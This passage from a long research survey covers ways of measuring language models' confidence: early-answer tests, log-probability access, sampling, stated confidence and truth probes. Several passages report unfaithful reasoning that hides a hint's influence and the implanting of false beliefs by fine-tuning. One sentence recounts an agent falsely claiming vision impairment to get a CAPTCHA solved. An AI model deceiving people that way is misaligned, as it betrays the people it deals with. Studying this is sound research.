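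On competition maths problems, the researchers then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning by up to 5 and forced a new answer. This is how often the original answer survived:

| Numbers changed | Edits up to the decisive sentence | Edits after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early reasoning clearly affected the answer here. However, the curves look sudden partly because the study left out questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning and those where its confidence rose by less than 0.5. The comparison between early and later edits is also uneven, because edits after the decisive sentence left the original derivation for the model to use, while early edits were not followed by any text that could have corrected them.

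Later checking may therefore be unnecessary when the derivation is sound but still valuable when it isn't. Lanham and colleagues came closer to testing this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning, since the model could continue after the mistake. But if the answer didn't change, the model may have either ignored the reasoning or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

The clearest support for the sceptical reading comes from biases that the reasoning doesn't mention. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found such cases with ordinary questions. Cox and colleagues report that models lean systematically towards "yes" or "no" on pairs such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", then justify each answer. Models trained to reason did this less, but they still did it. A bias towards "yes" can therefore persist even when the model writes out its reasoning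 before answering.

Even then, the shape of a probability curve can't show whether the reasoning is honest. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added a hint to the prompt, such as a professor's opinion, and examined cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. In some distilled models, the reasoning raised the probability of the suggested answer step by step, though the model never acknowledged the hint. In reasoning models, the curve was often flat even when the model openly credited the hint.

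### Whether a forced answer is one the model would have given

Models rarely encounter reasoning that is cut off partway and followed by an answer. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models to answer from shortened reasoning, which made those answers more accurate, especially when little of the reasoning remained. If a model without this training is forced to answer early, its answer can therefore understate what it could have concluded from the same text.

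When Lewis-Lim and colleagues had the distilled model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer without reasoning, it got 19% on commonsense questions with five options, about what guessing gives, but 86% on reading-comprehension questions from the law school admission test. An instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size got 87% on the commonsense questions, also without reasoning.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute the distilled models' reliance on reasoning to greater initial uncertainty and suggest that training on worked solutions may be responsible. It seems at least as likely that the forced answer sometimes failed to reflect what the model could do. The researchers compared only the option letters with each other, so the scores would not have shown whether the letters' total probability was low. Some of the 65% of answers that changed may therefore have been poorly measured at the start.

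Cutting a reasoning text short also removes information. *CRoS* (2026) argues that early answering confuses the loss of this information with the effect of the reasoning process. When researchers trained models with a reward for changing their answers after a cut, the models wrote 350 tokens on average, and only 27% of their reasoning texts explicitly derived the answer. Models rewarded only for correct answers wrote 1,890 tokens on average. A high score on the early-answering test therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is informative.

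One can also let the model continue from the cut many times and count its final answers, instead of forcing an answer there. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) did this with 16 models on maths and science questions. The share of continuations that end in a given answer estimates how likely the model is to reach that answer from the cut. In the earlier example with a direct score of 0.70 and a 40% chance of ending in "True", the forced curve starts at 0.70 and the sampled curve at 0.40.

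By the law of total probability, the sampled probability of "True" equals its average value after the next sentence, taken over everything the model might write. It can move up or down in a single run but can't rise on average. Forced answers don't follow this rule, so a rising forced curve may mean only that the model is getting better at answering from the text so far.

Sampling can also show how the most likely answer changes during the reasoning, which the final answer alone does not reveal. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues distinguish a "rescue", where the correct answer becomes the most likely one only during the reasoning, from an "escape", where the correct answer starts out most likely but then stops being so. Models with similar accuracy had quite different mixtures of these patterns. Sampling takes a lot of computation, however, because every point on the curve requires many complete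 continuations.

Even one continuation can help indicate whether an answer is correct. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cut reasoning texts partway and had the model rewrite the rest. The model reached its original answer again more often when that answer was correct.

### What a direct score predicts, by task

For recall questions and quick judgements of plausibility or acceptability, the direct verdict usually predicts the reasoned one. Cox and colleagues' near-perfect predictions used activations, though, and an answer word may carry less of that information. On anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 75% of the time without reasoning and 87% with it, so at least 12% of its verdicts differed, even though the activations predicted the verdicts after reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000. The prompts also differed, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

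Forecasting questions are an intermediate case. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that forced answers matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions. On about two thirds of them, reasoning concentrated more probability on the candidate that was already leading.

For arithmetic, logic puzzles and other tasks with several dependent steps, the direct verdict poorly predicts the verdict given after reasoning. A direct score near zero doesn't mean that the verdict after reasoning is equally likely to be true or false, as the claim about 391 shows.

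The size of the direct score also helps indicate whether the verdict was settled before the reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers with and without reasoning agreed mostly on questions where the model started with a strong preference. *Think or Not?* (2025) found that initial confidence was higher on questions the model went on to answer correctly. But a strong preference can also come from a learned misconception, which reasoning may leave unchanged.

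The relationship between the direct score and the verdict after reasoning is easy to measure for a particular model and type of claim. One can score a few hundred claims directly, run the model several times with reasoning on each, and group the claims by the size of the direct score. If 95% of verdicts stay the same after reasoning when the direct score is above 3 or below −3, but only 60% do when it is between −1 and 1, one can use the direct score to choose which claims are worth the extra computation.

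## Which providers return log-probabilities, why others withhold them, and what can replace them

Sorting claims by their direct score requires the model's log-probabilities, which are no longer available for several of the most capable commercial models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the probability of every token in its vocabulary. A commercial model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through an API (application programming interface) that returns only what the provider decides to send.

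### Access in late 2026

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the main providers returned up to early 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and its developer guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, cover the newer OpenAI models. Together with two academic studies, they give this picture:

| Model | Released | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 most probable tokens |
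| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| OpenAI GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | December 2025 and March 2026 | Up to 5 tokens, in some configurations |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | None |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Up to 5 tokens, with reasoning off |
| OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | None |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 20 most probable tokens |
| Google Gemini 3 series | From November 2025 | None |
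| Anthropic Claude, all models | – | None, at any time |
| Open-weight models on hosting services | Surveyed in 2025 | Often none, otherwise 5 to 20 tokens |

At OpenAI, access to log-probabilities depends on whether the model reasons. OpenAI tells developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so the instruction always applies to those two. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, from 17 November 2026, doesn't mention log-probabilities.

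Even where OpenAI allows log-probabilities, they have been unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that some reasoning models reject the request with a clear message that log-probabilities are unsupported. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 instead returned an unexplained server error when a user asked for two or more alternatives per position. A request that left out one of two necessary settings succeeded but returned no log-probabilities. One user later found that GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 tokens, although Hsiao gives its limit as five. It is worth sending a test request before planning a study around any of these models.

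Google's Gemini 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities, according to a reply on its developer forum. J_Kvt had asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether the missing values were a bug, and was told that this is "WAI" (working as intended). Hsiao also lists the change, and dates it to Gemini 3.0 Pro.

For open-weight models, access depends on the host. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers. It found 813 endpoints, each being one model served by one provider. Of these, 710 answered a simple request, and 164 of those (23%) returned log-probabilities when asked. Many of the 103 that didn't answer had only hit a rate limit, so the share of all endpoints that return log-probabilities could be anywhere from 20% to 33%.

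Fireworks AI and Azure returned log-probabilities for 5 tokens per position, xAI for 8 and the other providers for 20. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API. This makes scoring a single answer word slightly more expensive on OpenRouter. The survey is about a year old and counts a popular model once for every host, so it doesn't show what share of models or of use has log-probabilities.

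### Why providers might withhold them

OpenAI's changelog entry for GPT-6 Astra and its guide to GPT-6 give no reason for withholding log-probabilities, and neither does the reply on Google's forum. The usual explanations are therefore inferences from what log-probabilities can reveal and from when access changed.

One reason to withhold log-probabilities is to protect models from copying. Chauvin and colleagues cite two 2024 papers in which Carlini and colleagues and, separately, Finlayson and colleagues used log-probabilities to learn proprietary details of commercial models. These included the hidden dimension, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and the final layer, which turns those numbers into logits. Such details are far from enough to rebuild a large model, but companies usually keep them secret.

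Distillation, or training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, is a more direct way to copy a model's abilities. Log-probabilities make each output more informative because they show the probability the model assigned to each listed alternative. Distillation also works with text alone, so withholding log-probabilities makes it less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

The two 2024 papers can't fully explain why some providers withhold log-probabilities. OpenAI still returned them for 20 tokens per position with GPT-4.1, which it released in 2025. Anthropic had never offered them, even before the papers appeared.

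Providers may also withhold log-probabilities to protect hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the company doesn't expose the raw reasoning, although users can request a summary. Log-probabilities for the reasoning would reveal it directly, because each one comes with its token. Log-probabilities for the answer alone could also leak information about the reasoning. Chauvin and colleagues cite research from 2023 that recovered the text of a prompt from a model's output probabilities, and hidden reasoning, like a prompt, is text that the model processes before it answers.

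This explanation fits OpenAI's rule well, since the company blocks log-probabilities exactly when the model reasons. It fits Google's history less well, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, and Google returned log-probabilities for 20 tokens per position for that model.

Serving cost is the weakest of the three explanations. The network already computes the whole distribution to choose a token, so the extra work is mainly sorting, storing and sending the alternatives. Maintaining a feature that few customers use also costs money, and the server errors on GPT-5.2 would fit a feature that gets little attention. But OpenAI now sells a separate service that returns probabilities and charges nothing for output, which suggests that returning a few numbers isn't expensive in itself.

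### What evaluators lose

Hsiao complains that evaluation methods based on log-probabilities have become hard to apply consistently, and impossible to apply to the newest releases of several model families. Hsiao's study covers 18 models from several companies, but Hsiao could compare log-probabilities with other confidence measures on only four, all from OpenAI.

Losing access to log-probabilities can also distort comparisons between models. If a benchmark scores older models by log-probabilities and newer ones by their generated text, part of any difference in accuracy may come from the change of method. The earlier comparisons of first-token scores with written answers show that this effect can be large.

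Log-probabilities also help detect when a provider has quietly changed a model. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and compared the log-probabilities of the first output token over time. In a little over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

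In tests on models that the researchers had altered, this log-probability method distinguished altered from unaltered versions with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeating 100 algebra questions from MMLU and 0.670 for comparing sampled texts. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with sampled texts. Without log-probabilities, a researcher whose truth scores or error rates shift between June and August would find it much harder to tell whether the model changed.

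An API can return slightly different log-probabilities for identical requests. This happened with GPT-4.1, because the provider processes each request together with others and may send it to different hardware. Averaging the results of a few identical requests reduces this noise, which matters most for statements with truth scores near the threshold.

### What a truncated list still shows

If a provider returns only the most probable tokens, an answer word such as "False" may be missing from the list. Its probability is then at most that of the least probable token listed, but it isn't necessarily zero. The combined probability of all the missing tokens is at most one minus the sum of the listed probabilities.

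Let $p_{\min}$ be the lowest probability on the list, *S* the sum of the listed probabilities and *m* the number of False-forms that are missing. If the list contains no False-form, then

$$q_F \le \min(m\,p_{\min},\; 1 - S)$$

Suppose the API returns these five tokens, with ␣ marking a leading space:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| ␣True | 0.930 |
| True | 0.040 |
| ␣The | 0.020 |
| ␣Yes | 0.006 |
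| ␣true | 0.002 |

The three True-forms add up to 0.972 and the whole list to 0.998, which leaves at most 0.002 for the False-forms. The truth score is therefore at least ln(0.972/0.002) = 6.2 and the renormalised score at least 0.998, so the verdict is clearly "True". But the real total for "False" could be one in a million, which would give a truth score of 13.8, so the list can't rank this statement against others that the model also strongly favours.

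Longer token lists narrow the range of possible truth scores. If the same model returned 20 tokens and the last had a probability of 0.00001, three missing forms of "False" could have a combined probability of at most 0.00003, and the truth score would be at least 10.4. OpenAI's cut from 20 tokens to 5 therefore reduces precision most at the extremes, where many of the scores from tuned models fall.

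Writing zero for a missing "False" makes the truth score infinite. Some programs avoid this by substituting a tiny number such as 10⁻¹⁰, but then the score depends mostly on which number the programmer chose. The right substitute depends on which error is more harmful. Chauvin and colleagues use the lowest value on the list, which is the highest the missing token could have. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) look for signs that students copied answers from a chatbot, so they need a cautious estimate of how often the chatbot gives a certain answer. They count missing tokens as zero, which can only underestimate that answer's probability. A truth score that avoids overstating the case for "true" uses both rules, counting missing forms of "True" as zero and giving missing forms of "False" the highest value they could have.

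These bounds hold only if the API reports the original probabilities. Braun and colleagues note that some APIs might rescale the probabilities of the listed tokens to add up to 1, so the values would no longer match how often the model gives each answer. In that case, they recommend counting the answers the model generates.

Some requests in the OpenAI forum thread returned the probability of the token the model wrote but no alternatives. That probability still puts a lower bound on the truth score. If the model wrote "True" with a probability of 0.90, "False" has at most 0.10 and the truth score is at least 2.2. If it wrote "True" with 0.45, the bound is −0.2, so either answer could be the more probable one.

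A limit on the number of log-probabilities returned causes more trouble for rating scales than for true-or-false questions. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) compared several models on political science tasks. They point out that because GPT-6 Luna returns log-probabilities for only five tokens, some levels of a nine-point scale get no probability. An average rating calculated from these five tokens leaves out at least four levels.

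### Repeated sampling

If an API returns only text, the most direct substitute is to send the same question many times and count the answers. If a share $\hat{p}$ of *n* replies is "True", then $\hat{p}$ estimates the chance of that verdict, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With 100 replies and a share of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04, so the true share probably lies between 0.72 and 0.88. On the truth-score scale, that range runs from 0.9 to 2.0, which is too wide to rank statements of similar strength. Halving the standard error takes four times as many replies.

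Sampling is especially poor at detecting rare answers. If "False" has a probability of 0.01, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 100 replies. If its probability is 0.001, the chance is 90%. These probabilities correspond to truth scores of 4.6 and 6.9, so if all 100 replies read "True", we can't tell whether the score is 4.6, 6.9 or higher.

Braun and colleagues calculated how many matching replies are needed before one can say, with 95% confidence, that an answer's probability is at least a given value:

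| Probability at least | 30 queries | 100 queries | 300 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 59 | 165 |
| 0.80 | 28 | 87 | 252 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 96 | 279 |
| 0.95 | not possible | 99 | 292 |
| 0.99 | not possible | not possible | 300 |

Even if all 30 queries return the same answer, they show only that its probability is at least 0.90. This calculation assumes that the replies are independent and that the provider doesn't change the model between queries.

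Sampling settings can also bias the count. A temperature below 1 inflates the share of the most common answer. Top-p removes the least probable tokens before sampling, so a rare "False" may never appear, however many replies one collects. GPT-6 Astra doesn't let users change either setting. One user in the forum thread reports that some earlier OpenAI models rejected any top-p value other than 0.98. At that value, a "False" with a probability of 0.01 would never appear if "True" had the other 0.99.

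With a reasoning model, sampling measures a different quantity from the direct score. Each reply contains new reasoning, so the share of "True" replies estimates the average probability of "True" across reasoning texts. In the earlier example, the direct score was 0.70, but only 40.2% of runs ended in "True". A hundred replies would give an estimate of roughly 0.40, with a standard error of 0.05. More replies would make that estimate more precise but would not move it toward 0.70.

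To estimate the direct score by sampling, the user has to switch reasoning off, which GPT-6 Luna allows and GPT-6 Astra doesn't. An instruction to reply with only one word shortens the visible answer but may not stop hidden reasoning. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each reply, so users can check whether the model reasoned.

Hidden reasoning also makes sampling expensive, since OpenAI charges for it as output. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a million output tokens cost $50. If each reply uses 500 tokens, 100 replies to one statement cost $2.50, and a test of 1,000 statements costs $2,500, not counting the prompts. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Luna wrote about four tokens per answer in Denney and DiGiuseppe's tasks. Its output tokens cost $0.50 per million, so 100 of those answers cost about $0.0002.

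A precise estimate of a model's probability for an answer can still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, who estimated probabilities by sampling repeated answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two early Claude models. These estimates were poorly calibrated. The confidence that the models stated when asked was often better calibrated, in some cases with half the error.

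### Confidence stated in words

A model can also give a confidence score in its answer, for example "True, confidence 85". This works with any API and needs only one reply, but the score is part of the generated text. The model may have learned to write plausible numbers, and it can write 85 regardless of the probability it assigns to "True".

Older research mostly favoured log-probabilities. Hsiao cites studies in which models overstated their confidence and kept to a few round numbers, which creates many ties. In the Voss results discussed earlier, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence also did poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.518.

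Hsiao argues that this advice is out of date for the newest commercial models. The main test used 2,700 items from AggreFact, a collection of tasks in which a model judges whether a text is faithful to its source. In the basic version, the model answered true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, with instructions on what the numbers mean. A fuller version added a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past and a request to argue for "True" and then for "False" before deciding.

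The table compares the two versions for five of the ten models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true items and on false ones, and all values are percentages:

| Model | Calibration error, basic | Calibration error, full | Balanced accuracy, basic | Balanced accuracy, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2 | 4.4 | 81.7 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 13.5 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
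| GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 9.1 | 81.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 3.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1 | 11.2 | 83.3 | 83.0 |

Calibration improved in all ten models. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points in the older models and rose by 0.7 in the newer ones. Nearly all the improvement in calibration came from the warning, which on its own reduced calibration error by 4.5 points in the older models and 3.6 in the newer ones. The debate on its own made almost no difference to calibration.

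The warning presumably works because it lowers the models' stated confidence, which was too high on these tasks. On claims where a model is already too cautious, the warning could make calibration worse.

Hsiao's narrower comparison with log-probabilities used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as judges of news summaries and measured how well their scores matched expert ratings. The log-probability method, G-Eval, averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Agreement with the experts improved steadily across model generations for stated confidence but rose and fell for G-Eval. With the two newest models, stated confidence held up better than G-Eval on the more subjective criteria, such as whether a summary covers what is important.

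This supports using stated confidence to judge summaries with recent OpenAI models. It is weaker evidence for using it on factual claims, because the comparison included no true-or-false items or truth score. The two methods also used different prompts. In the full version, the model argued both sides before stating a number, so that number reflects its confidence after reasoning and can't replace a direct score.

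Denney and DiGiuseppe found that GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities were worse calibrated than those of JEV, a specialised commercial model, on all eight tasks where they compared the two. On a ninth task, classifying terrorist attacks into nine types, Luna wrote its probabilities in the reply and was better calibrated than JEV. This gives some further support for using written probabilities, but the tasks differ in other ways too, so it doesn't prove that writing the probabilities down caused the improvement. Denney and DiGiuseppe also cite research in which reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

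### Services that return a probability for each option

JEV, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, is a new kind of service that could make some of these workarounds unnecessary. The user sends a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and JEV returns a probability for each answer but no text. OpenAI followed in October with its Decisions API. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), it runs on GPT-6 Luna and is up to ten times faster than asking Luna in the usual way.

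Both services accept yes-or-no questions, so they return something that looks very much like a renormalised score. In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (2026), the developer Simon Willison asked the Decisions API whether a photo of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0.

That output also shows a limitation, because a probability of exactly zero has no logarithm. JEV rounds its probabilities to two decimal places, so the largest finite truth score one can calculate from them is 4.6, for a probability of 0.99. A probability rounded to 1.00 gives an infinite score. Because the probabilities cover only the listed answers, users also can't see whether the model would otherwise have refused or objected to the question, which the option mass would show.

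TypeSafe says it trained JEV to give calibrated probabilities, but it has published neither the training data nor the model's design. Denney and DiGiuseppe could therefore test only the model's outputs. JEV was better calibrated than Luna's token probabilities, but not consistently better calibrated than Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. On one task, the gap between JEV and Luna disappeared when Denney and DiGiuseppe averaged over both orders of the two options, so part of Luna's disadvantage there came from favouring an option because of its position.

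These services are convenient for sorting large numbers of claims, but they don't measure the confidence of GPT-6 Astra or Claude, because the probabilities come from a different model.

### An open-weight stand-in

The same objection applies to replacing the commercial model with an open-weight one, but the open-weight model gives the user far more information. Every token's probability is available, so none are missing from the list and the option mass is known. The user can prefill the response, and can read one score before any reasoning and another after it. If the model runs on the user's own computers, nobody can change it without the user's knowledge.

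Whether a stand-in is good enough depends on whether the claims or the commercial model are the object of study. Denney and DiGiuseppe gave GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B the same tasks, both with reasoning off:

| Measure | GPT-6 Luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, relevance of tweets from 2021 | 91.1% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy, relevance of tweets from 2023 | 84.2% | 79.6% |
| Correlation with experts, sentiment of tweets | 0.816 | 0.841 |
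| Correlation with experts, left–right position of parties | 0.844 | 0.755 |
| Party comparisons with a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99 | 74% | 16% |

Qwen is a reasonable substitute for classifying texts on most of these tasks. Its token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than Luna's did on all eight tasks where the researchers compared them.

Qwen would be a badly misleading guide to Luna's confidence. The last row covers almost 350,000 questions about which of two European parties is further to the right. Luna was nearly certain in about three quarters of them, and Qwen in fewer than one in six. Two models can therefore perform about equally well and still give very different probabilities, so a stand-in's score can't show how close another model came to the opposite verdict.

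To test how useful a stand-in model is for predicting a commercial model's verdicts, one can sample the commercial model's answers to a few hundred claims several times each and check whether they vary more when the stand-in's truth score is close to its threshold. If they do, the stand-in can identify which claims are worth sampling repeatedly.

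## What a truth score says about what a model believes

It is tempting to read a truth score as the strength of a belief, but other things can shape the model's choice between "True" and "False". The model may favour "False" because a user told it to lie, because it is playing a character who is mistaken, or because the user has just said the opposite. These invented scores for "The city of Riga is in Latvia" show how much the prompt could matter:

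| What the prompt adds | Truth score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1 |
| An instruction to answer every question falsely | −4.0 |
| The role of a traveller who thinks Riga is in Estonia | −2.5 |
| A remark that the user is sure Riga is in Estonia | 0.8 |

All four scores correctly describe what the model is likely to write next. Their average, −0.65, does not describe a belief or any of the four situations.

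Scoring many statements can help tell the causes apart. A model that lies on request has to distinguish true statements from false ones to get them all wrong, so its AUROC would be close to 0, which is as informative as an AUROC close to 1. A model that only repeats the user's opinion would have an AUROC of about 0.5 if users were right half the time.

Models also produce falsehoods without being told to lie. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a finding that chatbots gave more false answers when the prompt contained the biography of a less educated user. It also mentions a GPT-4-based agent that claimed to be vision-impaired so that a person would solve a CAPTCHA for it, after writing in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

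Levinstein and Herrmann argue that clever prompting can't get around this problem, because a model can base its response on anything the prompt includes or leaves out. Economists have raised the same doubt about experiments on people, who may draw conclusions from how the experimenter words a question.

### Reading activations instead of answers

A probe reads the model's internal activations, so in principle it can register that a statement is true even when the model is about to write "False". Marks and Tegmark looked for suitable activations in Llama 2 models, using the truth score as their measuring instrument. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model two solved examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run in which the city was Toronto, and recorded

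$$\ln P(\text{TRUE}) - \ln P(\text{FALSE})$$

Replacing activations at the city's name raised this score, as expected. Replacing activations at the end of the statement, where the model has processed the whole claim, also raised it. Marks and Tegmark suggest that these later activations represent whether the statement is true.

Their probe uses the same kind of direction as Cox and colleagues did, the difference between two average activations, here for true and false statements. If *h* is the activation for a new statement and σ is the function that converts a truth score into a probability, then

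$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$$

A probe like this could be detecting probable text rather than truth. To rule that out, Marks and Tegmark included negated statements, for which the more probable statements tend to be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's log-probability and its truth was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Marks and Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth along a direction that applies across topics. Changing activations along that direction made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

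*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models that give wrong answers in certain contexts. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answers from the models' activations even when the output was wrong. A truth score would probably have matched the wrong output, because it is calculated from the same probabilities used to generate the text.

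### Objections to probes

Levinstein and Herrmann tested earlier probes on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters and found that the word "not" was enough to break them. These are the accuracies at the fourth-last layer:

| Topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
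| Companies | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |

Marks and Tegmark chose simpler statements and deliberately tested negations, so their results partly answer this objection. But Levinstein and Herrmann also argue more generally that researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they know. Among those statements, the true ones are nearly the same as the ones that are commonly believed or easy to verify online, so a probe that had learned one of these other properties would score just as well. The same worry applies to truth scores tested on textbook facts.

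Levinstein and Herrmann also question whether a probe's probabilities belong to the model. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them and buys shares according to his own view. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Harding, under which an internal pattern represents truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong.

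A truth score avoids part of this problem because it uses the model's own probabilities for the answer words, with no outside classifier reinterpreting the model's activations. But the model uses those probabilities to choose one word, and the score doesn't show that the same information guides anything else the model does.

### Context moves both readings

The prompt affects probes too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a premise before each statement. For example, they put the premise that four children are playing in water before the claim that the children are wet. They then replaced the premise with an unrelated one, which shouldn't affect the judgement. They compared probes with an answer-word score, the renormalised probability of "correct" against "incorrect".

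The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. An effect of 1 means the unrelated premise moved the score as much as the relevant one did, and the ideal is 0.

| Reading | Accuracy, science questions | Effect of unrelated premise | Accuracy, picture descriptions | Effect of unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer words | 80% | 0.90 | 69% | 1.41 |
| Probe trained without premises | 93% | 0.90 | 84% | 1.11 |
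| Probe trained with premises | 96% | 0.58 | 94% | 0.72 |

The probes were more accurate than the answer words, but only the probes had labelled examples in the same format. An irrelevant premise shifted even the best probe's score more than half as much as a relevant one did. Random characters in place of the premise had effects of similar size.

Schouten and colleagues also compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version. In the later layers, the tuned model's probe scores depended more on whether the prompt called the premise correct or incorrect. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they contradict its own assessment. If so, deference to the user can affect the model's activations as well as its answer.

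### The case for "neither"

A truth score of zero can mean that the model has strong evidence on both sides or no information at all. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trace the problem to an assumption behind most probes, that support for a statement and support for its negation add up to 1:

$$P(x) = 1 - P(\text{not } x)$$

One proposal is to call a statement true if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, false if its negation has enough support, and "neither" if both fall short. Suppose a claim about an invented city and its negation each have a support of 0.05. Rescaling the two numbers to add up to 1 gives the claim a score of 0.50, the same as a claim with equally strong evidence on both sides.

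In their tests, probes that had learned only "true" and "false" often confidently assigned one of these labels to statements about things that don't exist. A probe that also learned a third class for such statements did much better. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. A measure of how many independent directions they form came to 1.93, where 1 would mean they lay on a single line and 2 would mean they were fully independent.

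The causal tests also weaken the case for a single truth direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations along each probe's direction. The mean-difference probe from Marks and Tegmark had the smallest specific effect on the correct answer, 0.155 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.439 for the three-way probe's "true" direction.

This is a good reason to offer a model a third option, but weaker evidence that models have an internal category for "I don't know". Names such as "Staakess" look odd as well as being unknown, and a probe might detect the oddness. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that such invented examples need further validation. Obscure real facts would be a harder test.

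### Implanting a false fact

Researchers rarely know what a model believes, which makes it hard to check any measure of belief. One way round this is to give a model a false fact and see which measures respond. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false facts, from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

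- a persuasive system prompt, meaning instructions that the model reads before the conversation
- AlphaEdit, which changes selected parts of the network directly
- synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true

Slocum and colleagues used "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model used the fact in other tasks, defended it under pressure and represented it internally like a true statement. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked direct questions and had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, and had another model argue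 against the claim for four turns.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The system prompt worked well in the practical tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Document fine-tuning passed most tests except on the most implausible facts. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. A single truth score for that claim would miss one of the two tendencies.

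Ordinary truth probes were easy to fool, because they usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false both after document fine-tuning and when the false fact was only in the system prompt. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts. These probes detected most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones implanted by document fine-tuning. The model may still believe a fact that a probe detects as false, because the probe may be responding to some quirk of the invented documents. One such probe relied partly on how "normal" a statement seemed.

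In one experiment covering only 24 facts, answer probabilities contained information about how a model would behave in other tasks after fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers had the model choose between the false and true versions of each fact and measured the probability it gave to the false one. This probability predicted how well the model would adopt the false version, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. The model's own rating of the fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, was a weaker predictor.

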